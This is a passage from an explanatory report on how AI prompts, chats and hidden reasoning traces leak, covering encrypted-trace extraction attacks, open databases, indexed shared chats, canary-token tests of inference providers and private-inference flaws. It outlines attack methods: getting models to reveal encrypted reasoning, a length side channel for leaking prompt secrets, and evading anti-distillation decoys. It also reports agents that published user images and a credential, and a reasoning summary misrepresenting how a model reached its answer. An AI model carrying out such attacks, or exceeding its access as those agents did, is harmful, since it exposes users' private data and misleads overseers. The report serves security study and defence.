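The remaining 64 of the 704 items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. The researchers suggest that users had deleted them from the visible text, or that the model had drawn on a memory of earlier conversations. Some may also be copying errors, since a key with one wrong character might not match the original.

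### How the companies responded

Green reported his findings to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing them on May 29. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce the problem. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for developers to its documentation. Green called Anthropic's decision reasonable, though he advised both companies to stop accepting blocks across sessions and accounts.

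Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July and shared the results with Microsoft, Hugging Face and the model providers before publishing in August. This time the providers acted quickly, and the attacks had stopped working by August. Panfilov and colleagues write that the main change was to accept a block only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, operators were already trying to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models in the first week of July, also without breaking the encryption.

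### Storing the trace or binding it to a conversation

The simplest fix that Panfilov and colleagues propose is for the provider to store the traces and give the customer only a random reference number. A published log would then contain nothing to decode. But the provider would have to pay for the storage and keep data that some customers want it to delete.

If the customer continues to hold the blocks, the provider can bind each one to its user and conversation. The researchers' design adds a fingerprint to every block:

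$$c_{n+1} = H\big(\text{user} \,\|\, \text{session} \,\|\, H(r_n \,\|\, s_2) \,\|\, s_1\big)$$

Here $H$ is a function that turns any input into a short fingerprint, $\|$ joins pieces of text, $r_n$ is the previous trace, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are extra values mixed in to make the fingerprint harder to guess. When the block comes back, the provider recalculates the fingerprint. A block from someone else's account would give a different result, and the provider would reject it.

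Strict binding would interfere with ordinary work, because customers delete old messages to save money, try two continuations of the same conversation, and switch to cheaper models. The researchers therefore suggest checking that blocks are in the right order without requiring every earlier block to be present.

Binding also doesn't protect logs that are already public unless the provider retires the old keys. Retiring them would make the published blocks permanently unreadable but would also prevent customers from resuming old sessions. Panfilov and colleagues propose a transition period in which customers could prove that they own a session and have its blocks reissued.

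No form of encryption can completely hide a trace from someone who can question a model that reads it. An attacker could replay a whole conversation in order and try to make the model repeat its earlier reasoning, so providers also need to train models to refuse such requests. Encryption also doesn't hide the length of a trace. Green showed that an attacker could use the length to learn a secret in an application's instructions, one bit at a time, by having the model do a long calculation only if the bit was 1.

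### The flaw in compaction

The August fixes left another route open. When a conversation becomes too long, OpenAI's compaction feature has a model compress it into an encrypted item, which the customer stores and sends back later. To write that item, the model has to read its own earlier reasoning.

Becker (2026) reports in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* that the security company Xint could get the model to preserve its reasoning inside the compressed item. OpenAI had stopped customers from moving a reasoning block to a different model, but compaction ran on the same model that had written the reasoning, so the rule did not apply. Customers could still move the compressed item, and Xint sent it to the older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which wrote out the contents.

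Xint found the flaw in August. OpenAI fixed it on October 23 and paid a $6,000 reward. Becker argues that the flaw made large-scale distillation possible. Mascellino (2026) notes in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that Xint did not test this by training a model on the traces.

OpenAI has since added more restrictions, according to O'Shei's summary of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20. The API now discards a trace if the customer edits an earlier message, and a filter checks whether the model is passing its reasoning to outside tools. In OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

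That is a large improvement against the attacks in the test. But at a 0.2% success rate, about 20 of every 10,000 attempts would succeed, and the test can't measure resistance to methods nobody has thought of. The compaction flaw allowed one such method, which used a feature that the earlier fixes had not covered.

### What secrecy costs customers

Customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't read. Earendil, a company that makes programming tools, complains in *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) that the encryption also ties customers to one provider, because no other company's model can decrypt the blocks. O'Shei adds that a trace often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it gives the user less chance to stop the agent before it does damage.

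Summaries are an unreliable substitute for the reasoning itself. On one math competition problem, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning described a methodical solution using the law of cosines. In the decoded trace, the model recognized the problem and stated the correct answer, 60, before doing any of the work. A customer who read only the summary would have thought the model had derived the answer.

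Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider leaving the traces of older models unencrypted, so that many more people could look for such problems. Older traces would reveal less about a company's best methods than newer ones, though they could still help a weaker competitor. Unencrypted traces would also let customers find and remove their own passwords before publishing a log.

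## Databases and conversations left open to the public

The passwords in programmers' published agent logs were encrypted, but many other conversations have been on the internet in plain text. This usually happened because a company left a database without a password or a search engine found a page that a user had created with a "share" button. Anyone who finds such a conversation can read it without querying a model.

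### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, while DeepSeek's R1 model was attracting worldwide attention, the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's systems from the outside. Its researchers found about 30 internet addresses under DeepSeek's domain. Most served things DeepSeek meant to be public, such as the chatbot and API documentation.

A server accepts connections on numbered ports, and websites normally use ports 80 and 443. The researchers also tried other ports and found 8123 and 9000 open. These led to a ClickHouse database that required no password. Companies often use ClickHouse to store and search logs.

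The database had a built-in web page where any visitor could type commands. One command listed all the tables, including one called log_stream with more than a million entries. Each entry recorded the time, the DeepSeek service involved and details of what that service was doing. The entries contained users' chats, API keys and information about DeepSeek's internal systems, all in plain text. (A million log entries are not a million conversations, since one request can produce many entries.)

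Visitors could also control the database, which would normally let them change or delete records. Wiz warned that, depending on the settings, visitors might also have been able to read other files on the same server, including passwords. Wiz's researchers didn't try this, to avoid intruding further. InfoQ (2025) reported that the exposure let attackers gain greater access to DeepSeek's systems, but Wiz had described this only as a possibility.

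Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told Reuters that DeepSeek took the database down less than an hour after the warning. He thought others had probably found it too, because it was so easy to find.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether that is true. The oldest log entries dated from January 6, about three weeks before Wiz published its report, but that doesn't show when the database became public. DeepSeek may have opened it later, or opened it earlier and deleted older entries. Only records of who connected to the database could settle the question, and DeepSeek hasn't published any.

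### 302.ai and other intermediaries

302.ai gives customers access to models from many companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, open on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The bucket held 17.6 million files, totaling 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026).

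Images, video and audio took up about 98% of that space. The bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs, which were less than 1% of the files but probably the most revealing. They contained prompts, answers, the model's name and the cost of each exchange. Some included home addresses and dates of birth, which users had probably typed in. More than 26,000 ZIP files held further conversations and the documents attached to them.

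Several of the logs came from a customer-service chatbot that belonged to a sex doll manufacturer. Its customers may never have heard of 302.ai.

The DeepSeek leak gave visitors control of a working database, while Cybernews reported only that people could read 302.ai's files. But the 302.ai leak shows an easily overlooked risk of using a model through another company. Someone who used Claude through 302.ai had to trust both 302.ai and Anthropic with the conversation, and Anthropic's security could not protect the copy that 302.ai kept.

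302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had downloaded them. This is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders can't normally see who has opened files in someone else's storage account.

Other companies that build products on AI models have had similar leaks. In 2025, Vyro AI, a developer based in Pakistan, left 116 gigabytes of live logs from three apps on an open server (Today's General Counsel, *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, 2025). The logs included authentication tokens, which can let a thief into an account without a password. A researcher could access 13 million conversations between people and Energize Lab's toy robots (TechSpot, *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots*, 2026).

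WotNot, which makes software for building chatbots, responded more slowly than DeepSeek did. It left 346,381 files, including passports and medical records, in a storage bucket open to the public. TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online* reports that the company took more than two months to close the bucket after the first warning.

### How common open databases are

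In January 2026, a security researcher called Harry found an open database belonging to Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Some users had asked the app to write suicide notes.

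The app kept its data in Firebase, a Google service that lets a phone app communicate directly with a database. The developer may have no server in between to check requests, so the database's own rules have to control who can read what. Safe rules limit each user to their own records, but careless rules let any signed-in user read everyone's. 404 Media explains that Firebase makes it easy for anyone to sign in.

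Codeway, the Turkish company behind the app, fixed the problem in all its apps within hours of Harry's report on January 20, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Harry then built a program that tested 200 iPhone apps for the same flaw and found it in 103.

That month, a public directory called Firehound, from the research lab CovertLabs, listed 198 iPhone apps, most of them apparently related to AI. 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data* reported that 196 of the 198 exposed users' data. The directory exists to list apps that leak data, and heise's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* notes that its selection criteria are unclear, so these figures don't mean that 99% of AI apps leak.

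Harry's figure of 103 out of 200 comes closer to measuring how common the flaw is, but it depends on how the researcher chose the apps. A much larger 2018 study by the security company Appthority examined 28,502 apps that used Firebase and found that about one in ten had an open database, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Firebase App Vulnerability Exposes Millions of Users' Data*. That study is now old and covered apps of every kind. So the mistake is common and developers have had years to learn about it, but it isn't clear that it is more common in AI apps than in others.

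Counts can differ even for a single app. Firehound reported 406 million exposed records from 18 million users of Chat & Ask AI. A record may not be a message, which could explain the larger number of records, but not why Firehound counted 7 million fewer users than Harry.

Apple reviews every app before selling it, but heise suggests that the reviewers mainly look for malware and violations of Apple's rules. They apparently don't inspect the databases that the apps connect to.

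### How a shared chat reaches a search engine

When a chatbot user clicks "share," the service usually copies the conversation to a new web page. Anyone who has the page's address can read it without logging in. The address contains a long random string, so nobody is likely to guess it. If the string has 122 random bits, a common length, and users have shared a million chats, the chance that a single guess finds one of them is

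$$\frac{10^6}{2^{122}} \approx 2\times10^{-31}$$

Search engines find pages using programs called crawlers, which follow links from page to page. If someone posts the address of a shared chat on a forum, a crawler can follow it and add the chat to the search engine's index. The chatbot's operator can prevent this by adding a "noindex" instruction to the page, which is a request for search engines to leave it out of their results. Without that instruction, people who have never seen the link may find the chat by searching for a name or phrase in it.

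### ChatGPT, Grok and Meta

In 2025, OpenAI let people who shared a ChatGPT conversation tick a box that let search engines find it. At the end of July, the magazine Fast Company found more than 4,500 shared conversations on Google, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search*. OpenAI at first called the label on the box "sufficiently clear" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*), but soon removed the option. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a "short-lived experiment" that had given people too many chances to share things by accident.

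OpenAI's first defense was accurate, since users had taken two deliberate steps. But Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills "short-lived experiment" where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) points out that many people tick every box they think they need to tick without reading the text. Some may also have thought they had to tick the box to send the link to a friend.

The first count was far too low. A researcher collected nearly 100,000 indexed conversations, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Many were harmless, such as requests for LinkedIn posts, but in others users discussed confidential contracts or relationship problems.

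Three weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, including medical questions, business details and at least one password. When users clicked "share," the service also published the link on Grok's website, though they had not ticked a box about search engines. PC Gamer notes that the service didn't warn them.

In June 2025, Meta's AI app had a public feed called Discover, where people could read users' chats without using a search engine. The chats often appeared with users' real names and profile pictures. Staunstrup (2026), in *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*, mentions conversations about custody disputes and tax evasion. Many users had not realized that pressing one button would publish their chats.

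### Claude in July 2026

Over a weekend in late July 2026, Reddit users found that a simple Google search returned many shared Claude conversations, as well as artifacts, which are documents and small apps that people make with Claude. Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026) cites reports of more than 200 conversations on Google alone and says that other search engines also listed some.

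The conversations reportedly included API keys, apartment access codes, clinical information and US Social Security numbers, though nobody has independently confirmed all of these reports. Schneier writes in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* that the artifacts included a therapy app and what seemed to be a tool for analyzing medical billing data.

Anthropic had labeled the sharing option "Anyone with a link." The company said that search engines could find a shared page only if someone had posted its link where a crawler could see it, and that it didn't give search engines lists of these pages. Some developers agreed this was not a privacy failure. IBTimes' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results* (2026) quotes one who pointed out that users had chosen to make the pages public, and adds that there was no evidence that unshared conversations had leaked.

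Anthropic's explanation of how the links reached Google is plausible, but it doesn't justify letting Google list them. Users who read "anyone with a link" can infer that a recipient could pass the link on, but not that a stranger without the link could find the page. A user who sends a link to a colleague also can't control whether the colleague posts it publicly.

Anthropic also had a warning in 2025, when search engines listed some Claude conversations and the company gave Forbes much the same explanation, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. The pages still had no noindex instruction in July 2026, as Staunstrup reports, though adding one would have taken very little work.

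The conversations had disappeared from Google by Monday, July 27, but Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that artifacts still appeared in its search results that afternoon. Mishcon de Reya could still find some on August 19.

### Why removal does not undo copying

Removing a page from a search engine's results doesn't remove it from the web. Google says only the site's owner can do that, and other search engines may still show the page. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) found that many of the Claude links still worked for anyone who had them after the results disappeared from Google.

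Even deleting the page leaves any copies in place. OpenAI had nearly 50,000 ChatGPT conversations removed from Google's index in August 2025, but Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) then found 110,000 in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, said he would probably honor a request from OpenAI to exclude them but had not received one.

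In one of the archived conversations, a user criticized the Egyptian government and gave enough context to be identified. The user might face serious consequences if the authorities found the conversation, and OpenAI's work with Google had not affected the archived copy.

The archive made copying easy because it publishes lists of the addresses it has saved. julian-b.xyz's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025) describes using these lists to collect 143,142 shared links from six chatbots, including Claude, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot, and writing a program to download the conversations. Each downloaded Claude page included the full name of the user who had shared it.

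A search of the conversations turned up an API token and several access key IDs for Amazon's cloud. An access key ID only works with a second, secret key, so the IDs don't prove that anyone could have used those accounts. But a user who has shared a working password or key should replace it, because deleting the page doesn't remove copies that others have already made.

### Internal files published by mistake

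AI developers have also accidentally published their own files. In 2023, Microsoft researchers posted a link to some image-recognition models. The link gave access to 38 terabytes of storage, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. It also let visitors change files, so an attacker could have tampered with the models before other people downloaded them.

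In 2025, an xAI employee left an API key in public code. For about two months, the key gave access to dozens of private models, including unreleased versions of Grok. Anyone who found it could have collected the models' answers for distillation, but could not have downloaded their weights.

Anthropic made two such mistakes within a week in March 2026. The system behind its website made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private, which left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to look. One was a draft announcement of Mythos, so competitors learned about the model and its unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws before Anthropic was ready to announce it.

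A few days later, Anthropic released a version of its programming agent, Claude Code, with a debugging file that let anyone reconstruct about 500,000 lines of source code. The company blamed human error and said no customer data or passwords had leaked. It asked GitHub to remove copies, but many people had already downloaded the code.

Claude Code is the program on the customer's computer that sends requests to Claude and carries out the commands it returns. Its source code doesn't contain Claude's weights, so nobody could use it to run the model. But a competitor could study how Anthropic divides a long task into steps, what instructions it gives the model and which features it has planned, and apply the same ideas to a different model. RAND's researchers had observed that such know-how is normally scattered across a company. Here, one file contained a lot of it.

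Attackers could examine the checks meant to stop the agent from running dangerous commands. The code also showed that Anthropic could add descriptions of fake tools to a model's requests, to spoil the data of anyone recording them for distillation. A distiller who knows about this can filter out the fake descriptions.

The leak probably did modest damage. Customers already had the program on their computers in a compressed form, and a skilled engineer could have worked out much of how it operates from that code. The leaked code also began to go out of date with the next release.

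### Why companies keep logs, and for how long

Companies keep logs for reasons such as tracing faults, catching abuse and training later models. Advertising is a newer reason. OpenAI now uses people's ChatGPT prompts to choose which ads to show them, according to *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026).

OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, and keeps most API logs for up to 30 days. In 2025 Anthropic began keeping conversations for up to five years if an individual customer allows it to train on them. If customers write at a steady rate, a company that keeps all conversations for five years holds about 60 times as many as one that keeps them for 30 days, and a leak could expose all of them.

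Using stored data for research can also expose it in ways users would not expect. In September 2026, OpenAI said its research agents had posted 53 images from users on outside image-hosting sites, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online* (2026). The company said it could not trace the images to individual users, which gives those users some protection but also means OpenAI can't tell them what happened.

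A court can require a company to keep data it had promised to delete. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's answers, including those in conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to look for copies of their articles in the logs. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention agreements, under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts and answers.

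OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved.

In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI argued that nearly all of the conversations were unrelated to the case. In January 2026, Stein upheld this order as well.

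The publishers had a good reason to ask for the logs, because only a sample of real conversations can show how often ChatGPT copies articles in ordinary use. Extraction studies show what it can reproduce when researchers try to make it. OpenAI's concern was also reasonable, because removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. Some of the ChatGPT conversations on Google contained no names but enough detail to help a reader work out who had written them.

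### Evidence of copying and the response of regulators

Most figures in reports about open databases measure how much data outsiders could have reached. There is no public evidence that criminals copied anything from DeepSeek or 302.ai. But at least one outsider, Harry, copied part of the Chat & Ask AI database, a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users, before Codeway closed it.

The evidence of copying is much stronger for shared chats, although nobody broke into a system to get them. Researchers downloaded them in bulk, and the Internet Archive still had copies. In November 2026, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reported that unidentified parties had accessed confidential data users had sent to MiniMax.

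Regulators have acted on a confirmed leak at least once. In March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' addresses and the last four digits of their credit card numbers. Italy's data-protection authority cited the leak when it temporarily banned ChatGPT, though it also objected to how OpenAI collected data.

Regulators also acted against DeepSeek in 2025, though none of their actions was a penalty for the open database. On January 30, a day after Wiz published its report, Italy ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data because it considered the company's answers about what data it collected and where it stored it inadequate. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app from February to April. In June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app because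 it sent users' data to China.

Shared chats raise a different legal question, because the user chose to share them. The GDPR requires services, by default, not to make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. Clicking "share" is an intervention, but a user who clicks it to send a chat to one friend has not clearly agreed to let everyone search for it. A regulator would therefore have a stronger case against Grok, which published the links automatically, than against ChatGPT, whose users had also ticked a box about search engines.

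## Testing whether companies that run models leak prompts

Wiz found DeepSeek's open database by examining the company's systems from the outside. That method can't reveal an intruder inside a provider's network, or a reseller that saves its customers' prompts. In 2026 HD Moore and other researchers at the security company Dragos tested for both. From July to November they sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services, then watched for anyone using the secrets. On November 19, Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that at least three providers had intruders and that some companies had ignored customers' privacy settings.

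### The companies between a user and a model

Suppose a lawyer asks an app to check a contract. The app adds its own instructions and the text of the contract, and sends everything to a router such as OpenRouter. The router picks an inference provider, which runs the model on machines it may rent from a cloud host. Some routers pass requests to a reseller first.

Encryption protects the prompt as it travels between companies, but each company decrypts it before passing it on. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that every company a request passes through can therefore see the whole prompt and answer.

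| Company | What it does | Where a copy can remain |
|---|---|---|
| App | Adds instructions and documents | Conversation history, error reports |
| Router or reseller | Forwards the request to a provider | Request logs |
| Inference provider | Checks the account and runs the model | Front-end server, monitoring tools, samples kept for testing |
| Cloud host | Supplies the machines | Memory and disks |

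A break-in at the router can expose account keys as well as prompts. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* points out that one routing program can hold the keys to a company's accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic and every other provider it uses.

Many providers promise zero data retention, but this covers only routine storage after they have processed a request. The provider still has to read the prompt to answer it, so the promise doesn't stop an intruder from copying the prompt then.

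An app's users often don't know which provider runs its model. According to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026), the inference provider Fireworks AI disclosed its second security incident in November 2026, which exposed customer data and some chats with Notion AI, the assistant in the notes and documents app Notion.

### How a fake key reveals a leak

Each of Dragos's prompts contained its own web address and credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the keys were real but opened empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. Security researchers call these planted secrets canary tokens. When someone tried a token, Dragos could look up the prompt that had contained it and the model, router and privacy setting used with that prompt.

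Nobody could have guessed the keys, because an AWS secret key has 40 characters, and if each can take 64 values, there are $64^{40} = 2^{240}$ possible keys. The keys could in theory have leaked from Dragos itself. But a thief with Dragos's list would have had keys from prompts to every provider, and in the largest theft, all the keys came from requests to one provider during a few short periods.

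A visit to a planted web address is weaker evidence than the use of a key, because security software often opens links automatically. The visit shows that a program extracted the address from the prompt, but not that a person read the prompt.

The method also can't show that a provider is safe. Suppose an intruder copies a share $f$ of a provider's requests and tries a share $q$ of the keys in them. The chance that $n$ planted prompts produce no alarm is

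$$(1-fq)^n$$

If the intruder copies 1% of requests and tries half the keys, researchers need about 460 prompts for a 90% chance of an alarm. If the intruder wants only the text and never tries a key, $q$ is zero and no number of prompts will trigger an alarm, so the three breaches detected are a minimum.

Dragos also traced the routes that requests took. It sent requests containing the address of an image on its own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its location. It also sent slightly faulty requests to trigger errors. A router that receives an error from the next company usually wraps it in its own error message, so the final message shows which companies handled the request. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

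### The three breaches

The earliest breach began in mid-July. None of the three providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

In the largest breach, an intruder took a couple of hundred AWS keys from one provider in late October. Dragos had sent each key in a single request, and the intruder got every request Dragos sent during the periods of the breach. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived.

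KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation and that, if it is correct, no retention setting could have protected those requests. But an intruder who could read a log of all incoming requests would have obtained the same keys, and in that case storing less would have helped.

The thief tried some keys within hours, looked for stored files and more passwords, and tried to add users who would keep access after the owner cancelled the key. The thief also tried to switch on AI models in the accounts, which on a real customer's account would have let them run the models at the customer's expense. AWS received tens of thousands of requests made with the keys. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the three providers, because secrets from both turned up on the same rented server.

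In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had a zero data retention setting. The providers may have stored those requests despite the setting, or the intruders may have copied them during processing. A planted key can't show which happened.

Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too. This is very likely, since the providers handled real and fake requests together and the thieves evidently couldn't tell them apart. But the experiment can't show how many customers the thefts affected.

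### Resellers and a laboratory that opened links

Other people collected prompts without breaking into anything. On one marketplace, which Dragos didn't name, requests go to whichever seller offers the lowest price. Some sellers turned on ordinary request logging and read the prompts. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to Dragos's test servers.

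The same Mac was also used to try several AWS keys, including one that Dragos had never sent to the marketplace. Dragos had sent that key through a different router, which was secretly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The Hacker News reports that the router's operator later told Dragos the forwarding had stopped. Sellers on the marketplace could therefore have read prompts from a customer who had deliberately avoided it.

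Dragos also found that the systems of a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The same systems opened links in prompts sent to US companies that host the laboratory's models. A customer might reasonably have assumed that prompts sent to a model running in the United States would stay there.

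Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of these prompts, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. The evidence shows only that someone had stored the whole link, perhaps in a log of web addresses.

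### What the companies did

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on November 22 that OpenRouter had removed three providers and withdrawn zero data retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's version of one model. OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. Many of those customers are software companies, whose users depend on them to pass on the warning.

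OpenRouter hasn't named the providers it removed, and Dragos hasn't named the three with intruders. Neither has said whether the two groups are the same.

MiniMax explained on November 24 that its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some requests that other companies forwarded, logged them and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked zero data retention. MiniMax said it had turned this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. It also said that, apart from those visits, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

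Dragos hasn't identified MiniMax as the laboratory in its report, but MiniMax has described the same kind of automatic visit, and MiniMax's logs held the kind of information that the person on Feishu had. Even if the purpose was security, keeping part of a prompt is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep nothing. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious than MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

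Together AI, another inference provider, disclosed a leak on November 21. It had saved samples of customers' prompts, mostly from four days in June and July, to test its software. Most customers would not have known these samples existed. One of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential that gave access to them. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five planted credentials. The outsider also tested secrets found in the samples, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

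### Contracts and privacy settings

A zero data retention agreement binds the company that signs it. If that company forwards the prompt, the customer also needs the next company to make and keep the same promise. OpenRouter lets programmers restrict their requests to endpoints with zero data retention and exclude providers that may store data. Turning off training in the account settings restricts less, because it still allows requests to go to providers that keep prompts for other purposes.

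A contract may let a customer claim damages after a leak, but the customer first has to find out about it. A provider that keeps no logs may be unable to say what an intruder took.

Public law has similar gaps. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid AI providers from unlawfully keeping or sharing identifiable records of users' prompts. But the rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't protect a foreign business that reaches a Chinese model through a router.

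Dragos recommends that customers choose their providers themselves and avoid reseller marketplaces. Buying directly from the company that runs the model removes several places where someone could copy a prompt, though that company may still read it. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models.

### Planted secrets as a routine check

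OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. Testing is a useful addition to contracts because it measures what providers do. Developers can also plant fake keys in their own prompts and treat any use of one as a leak.

The technique is already common elsewhere in computer security. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes leaving fake cloud credentials on decoy servers. A thief who tries one in AWS sets off an alert that includes their IP address.

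Once such tests are routine, thieves have a reason to look for them. They could wait months before using a key, or ignore AWS keys and sell the business documents they find. A dishonest provider could also try to recognize test accounts and treat them better than other accounts. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary-looking accounts and realistic prompts, but the tests still raise an alarm only after someone has copied the prompt.

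### Keeping prompts encrypted during processing

Confidential computing aims to stop the provider from copying prompts. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the hardware that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code running there and signs a certificate containing it. Before sending a prompt, the customer's program checks the fingerprint against the published code, then encrypts the prompt so that only the protected code can decrypt it. A router can forward the encrypted prompt without reading it.

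This could let customers check a provider's promise of zero data retention, since the published code shows whether the system stores prompts. But the certificate proves only which code is running, not that the code has no flaws or that the provider has put every important part of the system inside the protected area.

Both problems appeared in November 2026. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) links Dragos's findings to a breach at Phala, a provider that sells only this kind of protected service. The breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the intruder had also got into a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of its traffic, but sent none after November 11.

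At NEAR AI, the protection was on, but the code running inside it had a flaw. The program that served the models had a command for updating their weights, which an attacker could use to run other code. NEAR AI hadn't set a password for such commands, and a second flaw, in its own software, let outside requests reach them. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on November 8 an intruder could have observed requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users.

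The way a service exchanges encryption keys can be another weakness. Venice, which resells access to protected models, encrypts prompts on the user's device. But the key for encrypting the answer is sent in an unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. Someone who controlled the server could substitute their own key and read the answers.

Audits can find such mistakes, but there have been few. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services run on, from 2025. Volunteers do much of the other auditing. One group noticed in August that NEAR AI's commands required no password, but missed the two flaws that made this dangerous. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed the problem at Venice. An audit also covers a system only as it was on a particular day, and providers change their software constantly.

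These failures come from a small part of the market. Providers that use TEEs handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day. Larger companies are now interested, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. If private inference works as intended, a company that adopts it will no longer be able to search its logs for abuse or distillation, and will have to put any checks inside the protected code.

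Running an open-weight model on one's own computer keeps prompts away from all these companies. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists costs $6,950, and the company thinks that for most teams the expense makes sense only for their most sensitive work. Users also have to check that the model is running locally, because Ollama, a free program for running models at home, has a cloud mode that sends prompts to someone else's computers.
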